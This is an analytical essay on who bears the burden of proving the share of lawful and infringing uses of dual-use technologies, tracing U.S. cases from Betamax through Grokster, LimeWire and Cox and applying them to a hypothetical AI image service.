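# Who must prove the share of harmful and lawful uses of an AI system, and with what evidence

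## The question and the burden each side carried in the Betamax case

Many products have both lawful and harmful uses. A photocopier can copy a lecture handout or a whole textbook. A chatbot can explain a drug interaction to a nurse or, if its safeguards fail, help someone forge an invoice. When a court or regulator decides whether a company is responsible for what customers do with such a product, the answer often depends on what share of the use is harmful and what share is lawful, and on the burden of proof, which determines who must establish a fact and who loses if nobody can.

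The burden of proof matters more than usual with AI services because one party holds most of the evidence. Suppose a woman finds her face in fake nude pictures and sues the company behind an image-editing service. She alleges that people use the service mostly, or at least often, to make such pictures, and the company replies that they rarely do. A log of users' requests and the system's outputs would do much to settle the dispute, but only the company has it. She has her own pictures, some screenshots and a few press reports.

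American lawyers facing this kind of problem usually start with the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984), the Betamax case. By five votes to four, the justices refused to hold Sony responsible for what customers taped with its home video recorders. They disagreed sharply about who should bear the risk when the facts were uncertain.

### Two burdens and a standard

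The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker of a fact. The side that carries it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced or if there is none. In most American civil cases, that side must show only that the fact is more likely true than not, a standard called preponderance of the evidence.

Suppose the company behind the image service is liable if more than half of all editing sessions produce fake nudes, though no statute puts it this way. Each side hires an expert. One studies pictures found on public forums, the other interviews paying customers, and the judge concludes that the true figure could as easily be 40% as 60%. On the same evidence, the woman loses if she carries the burden of persuasion and wins if the company has to prove that most sessions are innocent.

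The burden of production is a lighter duty to put forward enough evidence on a point to give the decision-maker something to weigh. It can pass from one side to the other while the burden of persuasion does not move. The forum pictures might be enough for the judge to expect an answer, and the company would then be at serious risk of losing if it offered nothing. But once the company responds with its interviews, the judge is again stuck between 40 and 60, and a claimant who carries the burden of persuasion still loses.

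The 50% threshold in "more likely than not" refers to how sure the judge must be, not to the share of uses that are harmful. A judge can be nearly certain that 1% of sessions are harmful, or quite unsure whether 60% are.

Two more terms from copyright law are needed to follow the Betamax case. Contributory liability is responsibility for a wrong that someone else commits. Both lower courts quoted the same definition from a 1971 dispute over concert promotion, which covers anyone who knows of the infringing activity and "induces, causes or materially contributes to" it, but they reached opposite results. Fair use is the American rule that lets people copy a protected work without the owner's consent in some circumstances. Congress wrote it into the Copyright Act of 1976 with four factors for courts to weigh: the purpose of the use, including whether it is commercial; the nature of the work;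 how much of the work the user took; and the effect on the work's value or potential market.

### The machine, the parties and the two surveys

In 1976, Universal City Studios and Walt Disney Productions sued Sony, its American distributor, four shops, an advertising agency and one Betamax owner, William Griffiths, in a federal trial court in California. Griffiths was a client of the studios' law firm, and the studios asked for nothing from him. They wanted money from the companies and an order that would either stop sales of the Betamax or force Sony to make it incapable of recording copyrighted broadcasts.

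The Betamax had its own tuner, so a household could record one channel while watching another, and a timer, so the machine could record with nobody at home. It cost roughly $875 to $1,000, and a tape cost about $20. Two uses mattered to the case. Time-shifting meant recording a broadcast to watch it once later and then erasing it, and librarying, as the courts called it, meant keeping the tape. The lawsuit covered only free broadcast television taped at home for home use, not pay television, cable or the swapping of tapes.

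Sony could not see how owners used its recorders, because its only contact with them, on the evidence, was at the moment of sale. Each side therefore hired a polling firm to telephone owners. According to the trial judge's ruling, *Universal City Studios v. Sony Corp. of Amer.* (Ferguson, 1979), Field Research Corporation interviewed 805 people for the studios between June 27 and July 7, 1978, asking in each household for the person most familiar with the recorder. Crossley Surveys interviewed 998 for Sony in August, asking for the person who used the machine most. Sony also presented documents and witnesses on which broadcasters objected to home recording.

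| Figure | Whose evidence | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| 75.4% | Studios' survey | Owners: those who recorded for time-shifting half or most of the time |
| 96% | Sony's survey | Owners: those who had ever recorded a program they would otherwise have missed |
| 55.8% | Studios' survey | Owners: those with ten or fewer tapes in their library |
| 70.4% | Sony's survey | Programs played back in the past month: those the household had watched only once |
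| 7.3% | Sony's survey | All Betamax use: recording of sports |
| 58% | Sony's exhibit | Programs in one station's guide (62 of 107): those the station let viewers tape, at least on conditions |

The case produced many percentages, but as the right-hand column shows, none is the share of recordings that broke the law, which a layman would ask about first. Some are shares of recorder owners, one is a share of playbacks, one is a share of recording, and the last is a share of a printed list. To work out the unlawful share, somebody would have had to find out which recordings the copyright owners had agreed to, which neither polling firm did, and then decide whether taping without agreement was lawful, which was the point in dispute.

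The 58% figure comes from the spring 1978 program guide of Channel 58, an educational station in Los Angeles, whose manager explained it in court. Only 21 of the 107 programs, almost 20%, could be taped without restriction; the others that allowed taping set conditions, such as erasing the tape within seven days. The guide does not show what viewers actually taped, and an educational station was unlikely to be typical of American television in 1978.

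Universal supplied under 5% of what commercial stations showed in Los Angeles, and Disney supplied about an hour a week of network television plus one syndicated series. At trial, the two studios proved 32 individual recordings of their works.

### What the studios had to show, and failed to show

The studios did badly on the question of harm at the five-week trial, which was held without a jury. They admitted that the Betamax had so far caused them no measurable harm, and Disney had just had its eleventh consecutive year of rising profit. Their case for harm therefore rested on forecasts, but their experts could not say in which year the damage would begin or how many machines it would take to cause it.

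Ferguson listed the assumptions behind the studios' forecasts. A large proportion of the country's 75 million television households would soon have to buy an $875 machine. Many of them would also have to want and be able to afford stacks of $20 tapes, keep the tapes for years, and play them when they would otherwise have watched live television. Some of the predictions were also inconsistent. The studios feared that a bigger audience for the first showing would shrink the audience for reruns, yet under the pricing of the time a bigger first audience raised the price of rerun rights. Sidney Sheinberg, the president of Universal's parent company, conceded the inconsistency on cross-examination. Sony's survey did not support the studios either. In it, 81.9% of interviewees watched as much regular television as before or more, and 83.2% said their moviegoing had not changed.

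The studios also argued that once a court finds infringement, it should presume irreparable harm and make the defendant prove that no more harm will follow. Ferguson accepted that courts do this in ordinary copyright cases, where the defendant does the copying or controls it, but he refused to do it for the manufacturer of a machine with other uses.

The appeals court reversed in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Sony Corporation of America* (1981). Judge Kilkenny pointed out that lawyers normally treat fair use as a defense, which the copier raises and has to support. Ferguson's approach had left the studios with the "unenviable task" of proving that a defense did not exist, and of proving damage when everyone admitted that damage was extremely hard to prove. Kilkenny also concluded that home taping was not fair use, because the viewer did nothing new with the program.

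When the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court, Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, began with the ordinary rule that claimants must prove their claim. The studios had to show that Betamax owners had infringed their copyrights and that Sony should be held responsible. The Copyright Act did not address liability for other people's copying, so Stevens borrowed from patent law, where the seller of a "staple article of commerce", an ordinary product with real uses apart from the patented invention, is not liable for what buyers do with it. He wrote that selling copying equipment would not make a company liable if people widely used the equipment for legitimate purposes, and that it "need merely be capable of substantial noninfringing uses." Lawyers call this the substantial noninfringing use test.

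The Betamax passed the test on two grounds. Many copyright owners did not object to viewers taping their programs, and even taping without permission was fair use if the viewer was only time-shifting.

The second ground depended on who had the burden of proof. Stevens wrote that a court may presume that commercial copying will hurt the owner's market. If the copying is noncommercial, the owner must prove "some meaningful likelihood of future harm" by a preponderance of the evidence. The owner need not show present harm, since requiring it would leave no defense against predictable damage, and need not show that future harm is certain. A studio therefore had to prove only that there was probably a meaningful chance of damage from home taping, not that damage was probable.

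Even so, the studios did not meet their burden. Their experts had said at trial that time-shifting without librarying would do "not a great deal of harm." They said their greatest worry was philosophical, that the owner would lose control of the program. Most of their predictions depended on audience measurement, which Sheinberg had called a "black art."

The studios did not have to prove that people used the Betamax mainly to infringe, though their loss is commonly attributed to failing to prove it. Nobody disputed what the main use was. Both polling firms found that it was time-shifting, and the dissenting justices noted that both parties agreed. The dispute was over whether time-shifting was lawful. If it infringed, then most Betamax recording infringed, apart from whatever copyright owners had authorized. If it was fair use, most of the recording was lawful. The lawful share therefore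 depended on a legal question about market harm, even though Betamax owners' habits were the same either way. The U.S. Copyright Office's one-page *Sony Corp. of Am. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* accurately describes the studios' failure as a failure to show more than minimal harm to the market for their works.

What Sony had to prove is less clear. In summing up, Stevens wrote that Sony had "demonstrated" that many owners of programs shown on free television would probably be content for viewers to time-shift them. The evidence was mostly testimony. Officials of the baseball, football, basketball and hockey leagues and the head of an association of religious broadcasters said they had no objection to home taping. Fred Rogers, whose children's program *Mister Rogers' Neighborhood* reached more than three million families a day, called home taping a real service to families.

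But "demonstrated" describes what Sony did, and Stevens never said that Sony would have lost if it had called no witnesses. It probably would not have, because fair use alone made the machine's main use lawful. On permission, Sony seems to have taken on something like a burden of production and met it easily. A manufacturer whose product's main use was not fair use would be in a harder position, and the opinion gives little guidance on how much evidence it would need.

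### The share that nobody fixed

To decide whether the Betamax's lawful uses were substantial, Stevens asked whether it was capable of "commercially significant" noninfringing uses, but he declined to say how much use that meant. The majority saw no need to, because time-shifting at home would meet the standard however one understood it.

Ferguson had not found a percentage either. The studios had argued for an injunction on the ground that infringing uses outweighed the others. Ferguson answered that, "whatever the future percentage of legal versus illegal home-use recording might be," it would be extremely harsh to deprive the public of a tool capable of some noninfringing use. The justices disagreed about how to read that sentence and the lines around it. The majority read them as a finding that a significant quantity of programming was already open to authorized taping, with the potential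 for more, while the dissenters read them as a refusal to find the proportion at all. The dissenters were plainly right on the narrow point that the passage gives no percentage, but the majority's answer is that its test did not require one.

The U.S. Supreme Court came close to setting a threshold at one point, but it applied to the plaintiffs rather than to home tapers. Justice Stevens wrote that a copyright holder who sues the seller of copying equipment cannot win unless the remedy would affect only that holder's programs, or unless the holder speaks for "virtually all" copyright holders with an interest in the outcome. Universal and Disney together had well under 10% of the programming. A win for them would also have bound the producers of the rest, many of whom were content to have the extra viewers.

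The 1984 majority did not say what share of uses counted as "substantial," and later judges felt the lack of a number. Two decades after the decision, Justice Stephen Breyer read the Betamax survey as putting authorized recording at about 9%. The Court took up contributory liability again in the case of the internet provider Cox.

### Blackmun's dissent

Justice Harry Blackmun wrote for the four dissenters and disagreed at nearly every step.

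Blackmun's dissent treated taping a whole program at home as infringement unless fair use excused it. He described fair use as a kind of subsidy, in which the law lets a critic or scholar borrow from an earlier work at its author's expense because the public gets something new in return. In his view, a viewer who tapes a film to watch later adds nothing new. Such an "ordinary" use could still be fair, but only if it had no effect on the author's incentive to create, as when someone photocopies an old newspaper clipping for a friend.

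Blackmun therefore proposed a different rule of proof for unproductive uses, under which the owner "need prove only a potential for harm" to the market for the work, or a reasonable possibility of it. He reasoned that while the effects of a new technology are still speculative, actual or even probable harm may be impossible to prove, and that requiring such proof would cost owners their rights before anyone could measure the damage. Blackmun thought the trial judge, Ferguson, was understandably reluctant to predict, but had "misallocated the burden of proof" by making the studios bear the risk of that uncertainty. In Blackmun's view, the studios had shown a potential for harm that nobody could refute so soon after the Betamax was introduced.

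Blackmun listed ways that taping could harm the studios: people might skip the cinema, rent and buy fewer tapes, ignore reruns, and fast-forward through the advertisements that paid for the programs. He also argued that the recorder had created a new market of people who wanted to watch programs at times they chose, and who had shown they would pay to do so by buying the machine and tapes. He thought most of them would surely pay some royalty too, and that the studios were harmed by losing it even if taping left their existing income unchanged or raised it.

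Sony had reason to know what its customers would tape, and it had advertised the machine for recording "favorite shows" and "classic movies." Blackmun's dissent still accepted that makers of products like typewriters and cameras need protection from liability. Under his test, the maker should not be liable if "a significant portion of the product's use is noninfringing." If virtually all of the use is to infringe, so that nobody would buy the product for its lawful uses alone, the maker is profiting from infringement and should be liable.

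That test requires at least a rough estimate of the proportion of recording that infringes, which Blackmun treated as a question of fact. Kilkenny's court had argued that virtually all television programming is copyrighted and that the Betamax therefore had no substantial lawful use. Blackmun rejected the inference because the test concerns how much of the recording infringes, and people do not tape programs in proportion to how many are broadcast. Recordings of uncopyrighted works, recordings made with permission and fair use all count as lawful. Playing rented tapes or home movies is left out of the proportion, because those uses do not need the built-in tuner, and the studios did not object to recorders without one. Since Ferguson had made no finding on the proportion, Blackmun would have sent the case back for one.

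The most damaging part of Blackmun's dissent is his review of the majority's evidence on permission. The majority had never established whether the sports leagues that did not object to taping owned the copyright in the broadcasts. Even if they did, sports made up only 7.3% of use, and Sony's witnesses did not speak for every sport. The only witness who clearly owned a copyright and did not object was the owner of *Mister Rogers' Neighborhood*, and the majority cited nothing to show that anyone taped it. By Sony's own survey, entertainment shows made up more than 80% of what Betamax owners recorded. Blackmun also noted that Stevens had written the central sentence on permission as a hypothetical, about what follows if millions of owners copy such programs and if the proprietors welcome it.

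The dissenters' last objection was to the word "capable." Blackmun wrote that only the most unimaginative manufacturer would fail to show that a copying machine is capable of substantial lawful use, so the test would protect makers of products that people used almost exclusively to infringe. The majority had adopted the test out of fear that a finding of liability would take the Betamax off the market. Blackmun thought this confused liability with remedy. A court could order a royalty, or Sony might build a recorder that let broadcasters block the taping of particular programs.

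### Testing the two positions

The two sides were equally able to find out how people used the Betamax. Neither could watch people tape, but both surveyed them by telephone, with samples of similar size and similar results. The studios were better placed than anyone to show present harm because the evidence was in their own licences and receipts, so it was not unfair to put that burden on them. Judge Ferguson looked at the receipts and found that the studios had had record years.

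Future harm is different because nobody had the evidence. Without it, assigning the burden means choosing which mistake to risk, and Stevens and Blackmun chose differently. A mistaken verdict against Sony would also have hurt viewers and those producers who welcomed the bigger audience, none of whom were parties to the lawsuit. That is a good reason to place the initial burden on the studios. It is weaker if Sony could keep selling recorders and pay a small royalty, as the appeals court had suggested. Stevens replied in a footnote that a royalty on every recorder would let two studios with a small share of the programming license a machine that belonged to neither of them. That reply works against these two studios, but it would not work against a group that represented most of the industry.

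The two tests for harm are closer in wording than the justices' disagreement suggests. If the evidence persuaded a judge that home taping had a one-in-ten chance of badly damaging rerun sales within a decade, that would probably meet Blackmun's "reasonable possibility" test. It is unclear whether it would be a "meaningful likelihood", because Stevens did not define the term. The main difference was how they treated a forecast with little evidence behind it. The majority, following Ferguson, treated a chain of guesses as a failure of proof. Blackmun thought guesses had to be enough, because nobody could have had anything better in 1979.

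Blackmun's rule goes too far, I think one has to conclude, as a general approach to new products.

Almost any copying device could harm somebody's market, so if potential harm is enough, the claimant has almost nothing to prove. The dissent limits the rule to unproductive uses, which helps, but most uses of consumer products are unproductive in that sense. The argument about lost royalties is also circular. It relies on the lost royalty to show that time-shifting was not fair use, but the studios were entitled to a royalty only if time-shifting was not fair use.

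The majority also left unanswered Kilkenny's objection that fair use is a defense, and that the person who raises a defense normally has to support it. Stevens justified asking the copyright owner to show harm before a court condemns private taping by citing the public's interest in access to free broadcasts. That is a respectable policy reason, but it does not explain why a defendant who relies on an exception should be spared from proving it. A lawyer who wanted to confine the Betamax rule to private, noncommercial copying would start with that omission.

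Blackmun has the better argument on fact-finding. If the majority had relied only on permission, a few friendly witnesses and a figure of 7.3% would have been thin support for a ruling about millions of machines, and it would have been sensible to send the case back. But Blackmun concedes that if time-shifting is fair use, Sony wins under almost any definition of contributory infringement, because time-shifting is the main use. The missing percentage therefore matters only to someone who rejects the majority's view on fair use.

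A new trial would not necessarily have settled the matter either. Blackmun did not say which side should lose if the proportion could not be found. In his dissent he mentions the noninfringing use that a manufacturer "must show to absolve itself," which suggests that Sony would bear the risk, but he was commenting in passing on the majority's test. He also gave no figure, only "a significant portion" at one end and "virtually all" at the other. If the trial judge had found that 90% of recording infringed and 10% did not, each side could have claimed to have won.

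## How later courts moved the burden and used percentages

The Betamax majority had made copyright owners prove market harm, although fair use is normally a defense, and it had declined to say how much lawful use is enough. The Supreme Court returned to the burden of proof in a 1994 case about a rap song. The amount of lawful use came up in a series of lawsuits over music-swapping software, where the owners, unlike the studios in 1978, could sample what people were sharing and count how much of it was lawful.

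### Fair use as the copier's burden

In 1989 the rap group 2 Live Crew released a parody of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman" after the song's publisher, Acuff-Rose, refused permission. Acuff-Rose sued and won on appeal, partly because the appeals court applied the Betamax presumption that commercial copying hurts the owner's market. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994) the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice David Souter confined the presumption to plain duplication of a whole work for commercial purposes. A parody may well appeal to different buyers than the original does, so a court has to look for actual evidence of harm.

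That helped 2 Live Crew, but Souter also described fair use as an affirmative defense, and he thought a defendant would struggle to win without favorable evidence about the relevant markets. The group had filed sworn statements that its parody would not damage sales of Orbison's song. Neither side had offered evidence about the market for a rap version that was not a parody, which Acuff-Rose might have licensed to somebody else. Souter held that the missing evidence counted against 2 Live Crew and sent the case back.

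It is unclear how this fits with the Betamax case, where a gap in the evidence about future harm counted against the owners. One possible reading is that whoever relies on fair use always carries the burden of persuasion, but that courts presume no harm when the copying is private and noncommercial, and the owner must then produce evidence to displace that presumption. The Betamax presumption would then concern only the burden of production. But Stevens had told owners to show likely harm by a preponderance of the evidence, which is how lawyers describe a burden of persuasion, and Souter did not withdraw that requirement. The defendants also differed. 2 Live Crew had done the copying themselves, whereas Sony had copied nothing, and the studios had to prove that viewers were infringing as part of their own claim against Sony.

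If people use a product mostly for private copying, who bears the burden of proof on fair use can determine whether all of that copying counts toward the product's lawful share or its unlawful share.

A developer that bears the burden of proof can still win when evidence is thin, as Meta did in *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025). Thirteen authors sued Meta for copying their books to train its Llama language models. Meta formally had to establish its fair use defense, but Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for it without a trial. Testing had drawn no more than about 50 words of any author's book out of the models, and the authors had no data on the harm Chhabria took most seriously, a flood of machine-written books competing with theirs. He thought an argument based on that harm might win in many cases, but these authors had barely made it. Once Meta had presented some evidence, the authors needed evidence of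 their own, much as the studios had in 1979.

### Napster and Aimster

Napster was a free service that let people copy music files from one another's computers. On December 6, 1999, A&M Records and seventeen other record companies sued it, and the case came before Patel (2000), a federal trial judge in California. The companies asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that restrains a defendant before trial. To get one, they had to show that they would probably win at trial, which is easier than winning.

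The plaintiffs' evidence against Napster included a sample of the files on offer, from which later courts quoted a figure of 87%. In a footnote to the Supreme Court's 2005 ruling on the Grokster software, Justice Souter described this as the proportion of files available on Napster that were copyrighted. That is not quite the same as the proportion that were infringing, since a band can hold the copyright in a song and be happy for people to share it.

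Napster answered that its service had legitimate purposes, which the U.S. Copyright Office's *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* summarizes as trying out a song before buying it, getting access to music the user already owned, and receiving recordings that artists had agreed to distribute. Patel granted the injunction. On appeal, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2001) largely upheld the finding that users were infringing, but faulted Patel for looking only at current uses and ignoring what the system was capable of. Napster still lost because it knew of particular infringing files on its system and could have blocked them. The 87% figure therefore helped prove that there was a great deal of infringement, but it did not settle whether the Betamax rule protected the service.

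Two years later, another appeals court heard a case in which nobody had a percentage for lawful or infringing use. Aimster was a file-swapping service that ran on top of AOL's instant messenger, and its software encrypted everything users sent each other. In *In re Aimster Copyright Litigation*, Posner (2003) had to decide whether to uphold a preliminary injunction that had already shut the service down.

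The record industry argued that Sony's defense did not protect a service that knew of any infringement. Aimster argued that its system only had to be capable of lawful use, which it obviously was. Posner rejected both of these extreme positions. He compared a shopkeeper who sells slinky dresses, knowing that some customers are prostitutes, with the owner of a massage parlor whose staff sell only sex. The shopkeeper is in Sony's position, but the parlor owner is guilty of aiding prostitution, even though the staff and premises are suited to giving massages. Posner concluded that when a product has both lawful and infringing uses, "some estimate of the respective magnitudes of these uses is necessary" before a court can find contributory infringement.

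The industry had no such estimate. Its evidence was Aimster's tutorial, whose only examples of file sharing were copyrighted songs, and Club Aimster, a $4.95-a-month service offering one-click downloads of the 40 songs most popular with members, which were always copyrighted. The monthly fee was the company's only income. Posner accepted that this evidence did not rule out substantial lawful use, but held that it was enough, especially so early in the case, to move the burden of production to Aimster.

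Posner then helped Aimster by suggesting five lawful or arguably lawful uses of its service. For instance, new bands might waive their rights to win an audience, or a traveler might download a CD that he owned but had left at home. All five were possible, but the issue was how probable they were, and Aimster had produced no evidence that anyone had ever used the service in any of these ways. It had only an unsupported declaration by its founder, John Deep.

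Aimster could argue that encryption prevented it from knowing what its users did, but Posner treated deliberate ignorance as equivalent to knowledge. He called the missing evidence a "self-inflicted wound" for which Aimster had to take responsibility. He added that encryption protects privacy and that supplying it does not make anyone an infringer. But Aimster had not shown that its encryption, which shut out the service itself, gave users much of value or saved much cost.

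Shifting the burden is a sensible way to deal with a defendant who has arranged not to have the evidence, but it has limits. Posner relied on decisions about burden-shifting in preliminary proceedings, and the industry would still have carried the burden of persuasion at trial. His "estimate" was also an inference. He put the lawful share at something like zero because Aimster offered no evidence of it, and nobody had counted the files. That inference is safe enough when the company's own tutorial teaches infringement, but much less safe against a service with innocent marketing and a good reason for encrypting its users' messages.

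Posner also placed a second burden on the defendant, in a passage that has not held up well. Even if a file-sharing service had real lawful uses, he wrote, a provider facing substantial infringement would have to show that stopping or greatly reducing it would be disproportionately costly. Stevens had imposed no similar burden on Sony.

### Grokster and the unidentified tenth

Grokster and StreamCast gave away file-sharing programs that worked without a central server, so neither company could see which files people copied. Film studios, record companies and music publishers sued them both. The statistician Ingram Olkin designed a systematic search of the network that Grokster's program used. According to Breyer (2005), in *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd.*, Olkin classed 75% of the files available there as infringing and another 15% as likely infringing.

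The lower courts had nevertheless granted the companies summary judgment, a ruling without a trial that is allowed when the evidence leaves no real dispute about the facts that matter. They held that the software was capable of substantial lawful use and that the companies did not know of specific infringements in time to act on them.

Souter, writing for all nine justices, noted that the statistician had counted the files available on the networks, and that this evidence "does not say much about which files are actually downloaded." If a network held a thousand public-domain books that nobody wants and one hit song that a million people copy, over 99% of its files would be lawful but almost none of the copying would be. The reverse is also possible in theory. This gap in the evidence did little harm to the studios, because Grokster and StreamCast conceded that most downloads infringed.

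In *MGM v. Grokster*, the studios asked the Supreme Court to make the Betamax rule more quantitative by denying protection to products used "principally" for infringement. The Court declined and decided the case on a theory of inducement instead. Under Justice Souter's opinion, a company that distributes a product with the purpose of promoting its use to infringe is liable for the infringement that follows. There was plenty of evidence of that purpose. Grokster and StreamCast had both courted former Napster users, neither had tried to filter out copyrighted files, and both sold advertising that became more valuable as people shared more files. StreamCast's chief technology officer had also written that the goal was to get sued because it would bring publicity.

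The percentage matters less in a case of this kind. The copyright owners must prove that some infringement took place, and Souter found evidence of it "on a gigantic scale." He added that an exact calculation of infringing use might matter for damages but was not needed for the claim to proceed.

Six of the justices still argued about the Betamax rule, and they split evenly. Breyer, joined by Stevens and Sandra Day O'Connor, thought Grokster satisfied it. If 90% of files were infringing or probably infringing, about 10% apparently were not. Breyer compared that with a survey in the Betamax record that found about 9% of recordings were of sports, religious and educational programs whose owners did not object to taping. He read the 1984 opinion as holding that this 9% was "substantial" enough by itself, with fair use as an additional ground, so he reasoned that Grokster's 10% was substantial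 too.

Breyer accepted that a 10% share of lawful use might well be too low if it never changed. But the word "capable" means that a court must also consider future uses, and he expected lawful swapping to grow as people exchanged research data, free software, podcasts and old films. The likelihood of that growth had to be plausible and more than theoretical, and he thought the record met that standard.

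Ruth Bader Ginsburg, joined by William Rehnquist and Anthony Kennedy, disagreed with almost all of this. Her best point was that Breyer had counted the 10% as lawful, although the studios' expert evidence was that there was too little information to tell what those files were or whether they infringed.

Ginsburg also examined each of the sworn statements on lawful use. Brewster Kahle, whose archive put old films online, declared that he welcomed their redistribution by Grokster users, but testified that he knew of nobody who had downloaded one that way. Richard Prelinger, whose films the archive had put online, signed a similar declaration but said in his deposition, "I have no understanding of Grokster." Some of the other statements described the benefits of peer-to-peer technology in general rather than the two products at issue. Ginsburg did not think a large absolute number of lawful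 copies would be enough, since it could be a tiny fraction of the billions of files people shared each month. She concluded that the evidence did not establish, beyond genuine dispute, a reasonable prospect that substantial lawful use would develop.

Breyer and Ginsburg disagreed about which side should lose when the share of lawful use is unknown. Breyer wrote that the studios had offered nothing to show a significant quantitative difference from the Betamax case, so he held the gap in the evidence against them. Ginsburg wanted firmer proof from the companies. Breyer objected that if inventors had to defend their products with business plans, profit forecasts and projected modifications, every new copying technology would carry the risk of a long trial, with statutory damages of up to $30,000 for each infringed work if the inventor guessed wrong. He also doubted that judges could predict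 markets well.

Ginsburg is right on the numbers, because the 9% and the 10% measure different things. Of the recordings people had actually made, 9% were of programs whose owners were on record as not objecting. The 10% was a share of the files on a network, and nobody knew what those files were. The 9% was also not the whole lawful share of Betamax use, because the majority had held that time-shifting was fair use, and time-shifting was most of what Betamax owners did. In Breyer's favor, Stevens, who wrote the Betamax opinion, signed Breyer's reading of it.

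The cases also differed in how much the plaintiffs owned. Universal and Disney owned well under a tenth of television programming, while the plaintiffs in Grokster owned or controlled the 75% of files that Olkin's study identified as infringing. The 1984 concern about letting two small owners speak for a whole industry was therefore much weaker in Grokster.

### Two samples of LimeWire

The most careful count in this line of cases came from a lawsuit that thirteen record companies filed in 2006 against the maker of LimeWire, a file-sharing program released in August 2000. The companies hired Richard Waterman, a statistician who taught at the Wharton School. *Expert Report of Dr. Richard Waterman* (April 2008) sets out each step of the count. It measures both the files on offer and the files people want, because the two can differ.

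The team first built a list of available files by running LimeWire's "What's New" search from computers in five American cities. The search returned files from users who happened to be connected. The team picked a file at random and requested a list of everything else its owner was sharing from the computer that held it. After ten such requests they disconnected, joined a different part of the network and started again. Over a week they collected 7,691,324 hashes, short codes computed from a file's contents that identify it. Removing duplicates from the same internet address left 6,908,689.

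Waterman then used random numbers to select entries from the list, giving each an equal chance. The team downloaded the files, replacing any that failed after ten attempts, and threw out those that contained viruses or appeared to be child pornography. A separate team under Eric German identified the first 1,800 remaining files and determined whether anyone had authorized their free distribution.

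| What the file turned out to be | Files | Share of the 1,774 files counted |
|---|---|---|
| Infringing, confirmed by the record company that owned it | 774 | 43.6% |
| Highly likely infringing | 870 | 49.0% |
| Highly likely lawful | 38 | 2.1% |
| Part of the LimeWire program itself | 18 | 1.0% |
| Impossible to identify, or status unknown | 74 | 4.2% |
| Spam or decoy files | 17 | Left out |
| Pornography | 9 | Left out |

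The first two rows total 92.7%, with a margin of error of ±1.2 percentage points. Lawful files made up 3.2%, and about a third of those were pieces of LimeWire's own software. Waterman, unlike Breyer, put the unidentified files in a separate category. Counting all 74 as lawful would have more than doubled the lawful share, from 3.2% to 7.3%.

To measure demand, the team offered the sampled files to other LimeWire users for a week and logged each request to download one. They transferred no files and ignored repeat requests for the same file from the same address. Of 1,625 requests for files whose status they knew, 1,606 (98.8%) were for infringing or probably infringing files and 19 were for lawful ones.

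As Souter had suspected, lawful files made up a smaller share of requests than of the files available. In the sample, infringing files averaged about one request each, and lawful files averaged about a third of a request. A court that looked only at the files available would have overstated the lawful share of demand nearly threefold.

Waterman put the margin of error on the 98.8% figure at half a percentage point. That is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats requests as independent, while they tend to concentrate on a few popular songs. The figure also measures requests rather than completed downloads. Because it is so close to 100%, neither weakness could have changed the overall conclusion.

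LimeWire offered no study of its own but objected that the record companies had helped to collect and classify the files, that the categories were improper, and that leaving out 26 files had skewed the result. Wood (2010), in *Arista Records LLC v. Lime Group LLC*, rejected each objection. She ruled that a party may assist its expert, that other courts had approved nearly identical categories, and that leaving out 26 of 1,800 files made no real difference. Excluding them raises the infringing share from 91.3% (1,644 of 1,800) to 92.7% (1,644 of 1,774). Her opinion rounds the second figure to 93% but describes the 1,800-file sample. The party offering an expert must show by a preponderance of the evidence that the method is reliable, and Wood found that the companies had done so.

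LimeWire argued that evidence of files available and downloads requested does not establish that anybody infringed, and some courts had agreed. Wood did not need to settle the question because the companies had other proof, including hard drives with copies of their recordings that LimeWire users had demonstrably shared. The study showed the scale of the infringement. The share of requests made it "nearly certain that most actual downloads involve unauthorized content," which helped to show that LimeWire knew what its users were doing. Together with internal documents, advertisements aimed at Napster users and a filter that the company had left switched off by default, this was enough for Wood to find the company liable for inducement without a trial.

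The companies also claimed ordinary contributory infringement, which did not require them to prove that LimeWire intended to encourage copying. LimeWire answered, under Betamax, that its program was capable of substantial lawful use, and pointed to public-domain books, archival films and musicians who gave their work away. Surprisingly, even with the measured figure of 98.8%, Wood held that she could not decide the point. The record contained too little evidence on whether the potential lawful uses were technically feasible or commercially viable, so that claim would have to go to trial.

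These percentages are easily misreported. In one footnote, she writes that about 9% of Betamax use was for time-shifting and that the Supreme Court found this sufficient. But the 9% was the share of recordings that were authorized, and time-shifting was the machine's main use. A reader who relies on the footnote will conclude that the justices protected a product for which only 9% of total use was lawful, which makes the test look much easier to pass than the 1984 ruling justifies.

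LimeWire also partly tests Breyer's forecast that lawful swapping would become increasingly common. Its program used Gnutella, the network on which StreamCast's software had run. Three years after the forecast, lawful swapping made up just over 1% of the requests that Waterman logged. Breyer wanted to protect technology in general more than any one company, and he expressly allowed that Grokster might have no interest in developing lawful uses. Still, Ginsburg's skepticism proved more accurate for this kind of product.

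### Cox and the narrowing of liability

Much of this law now matters less. On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court decided a case about Cox, an internet provider with about 6 million subscribers. Sony Music and other music companies had hired MarkMonitor, whose software detects illegal copying and traces it to an internet address. Over roughly two years, MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices of infringement. Cox warned subscribers and sometimes suspended them, but during that period it cut off only 32 for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion. The appeals court threw out the award but agreed that Cox was liable for continuing to serve people it knew were infringing.

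In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, said that a provider is liable for its users' infringement only if it intended its service to be used that way. To prove that intent, a copyright owner "must show one of two things", either that the provider induced the infringement through specific acts or that the service was "tailored to infringement." A service is tailored to infringement if it has no capacity for significant lawful use, which is the Betamax test in reverse. Knowing that some customers will infringe and failing to stop them is not enough. The music companies lost because Cox had discouraged infringement and internet access has many lawful uses.

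If each of the 163,148 notices had concerned a different subscriber, they would have covered about 2.7% of Cox's customers. The true proportion was lower because some subscribers received many notices. The infringing share of Cox's traffic could be larger than that, because MarkMonitor looked only for its clients' works and could report only what it detected. It could also be smaller, because a subscriber who drew a notice presumably also used the connection for email and homework. Thomas did not need to work out these shares, because no plausible figure would have changed the result for a service with so many lawful uses.

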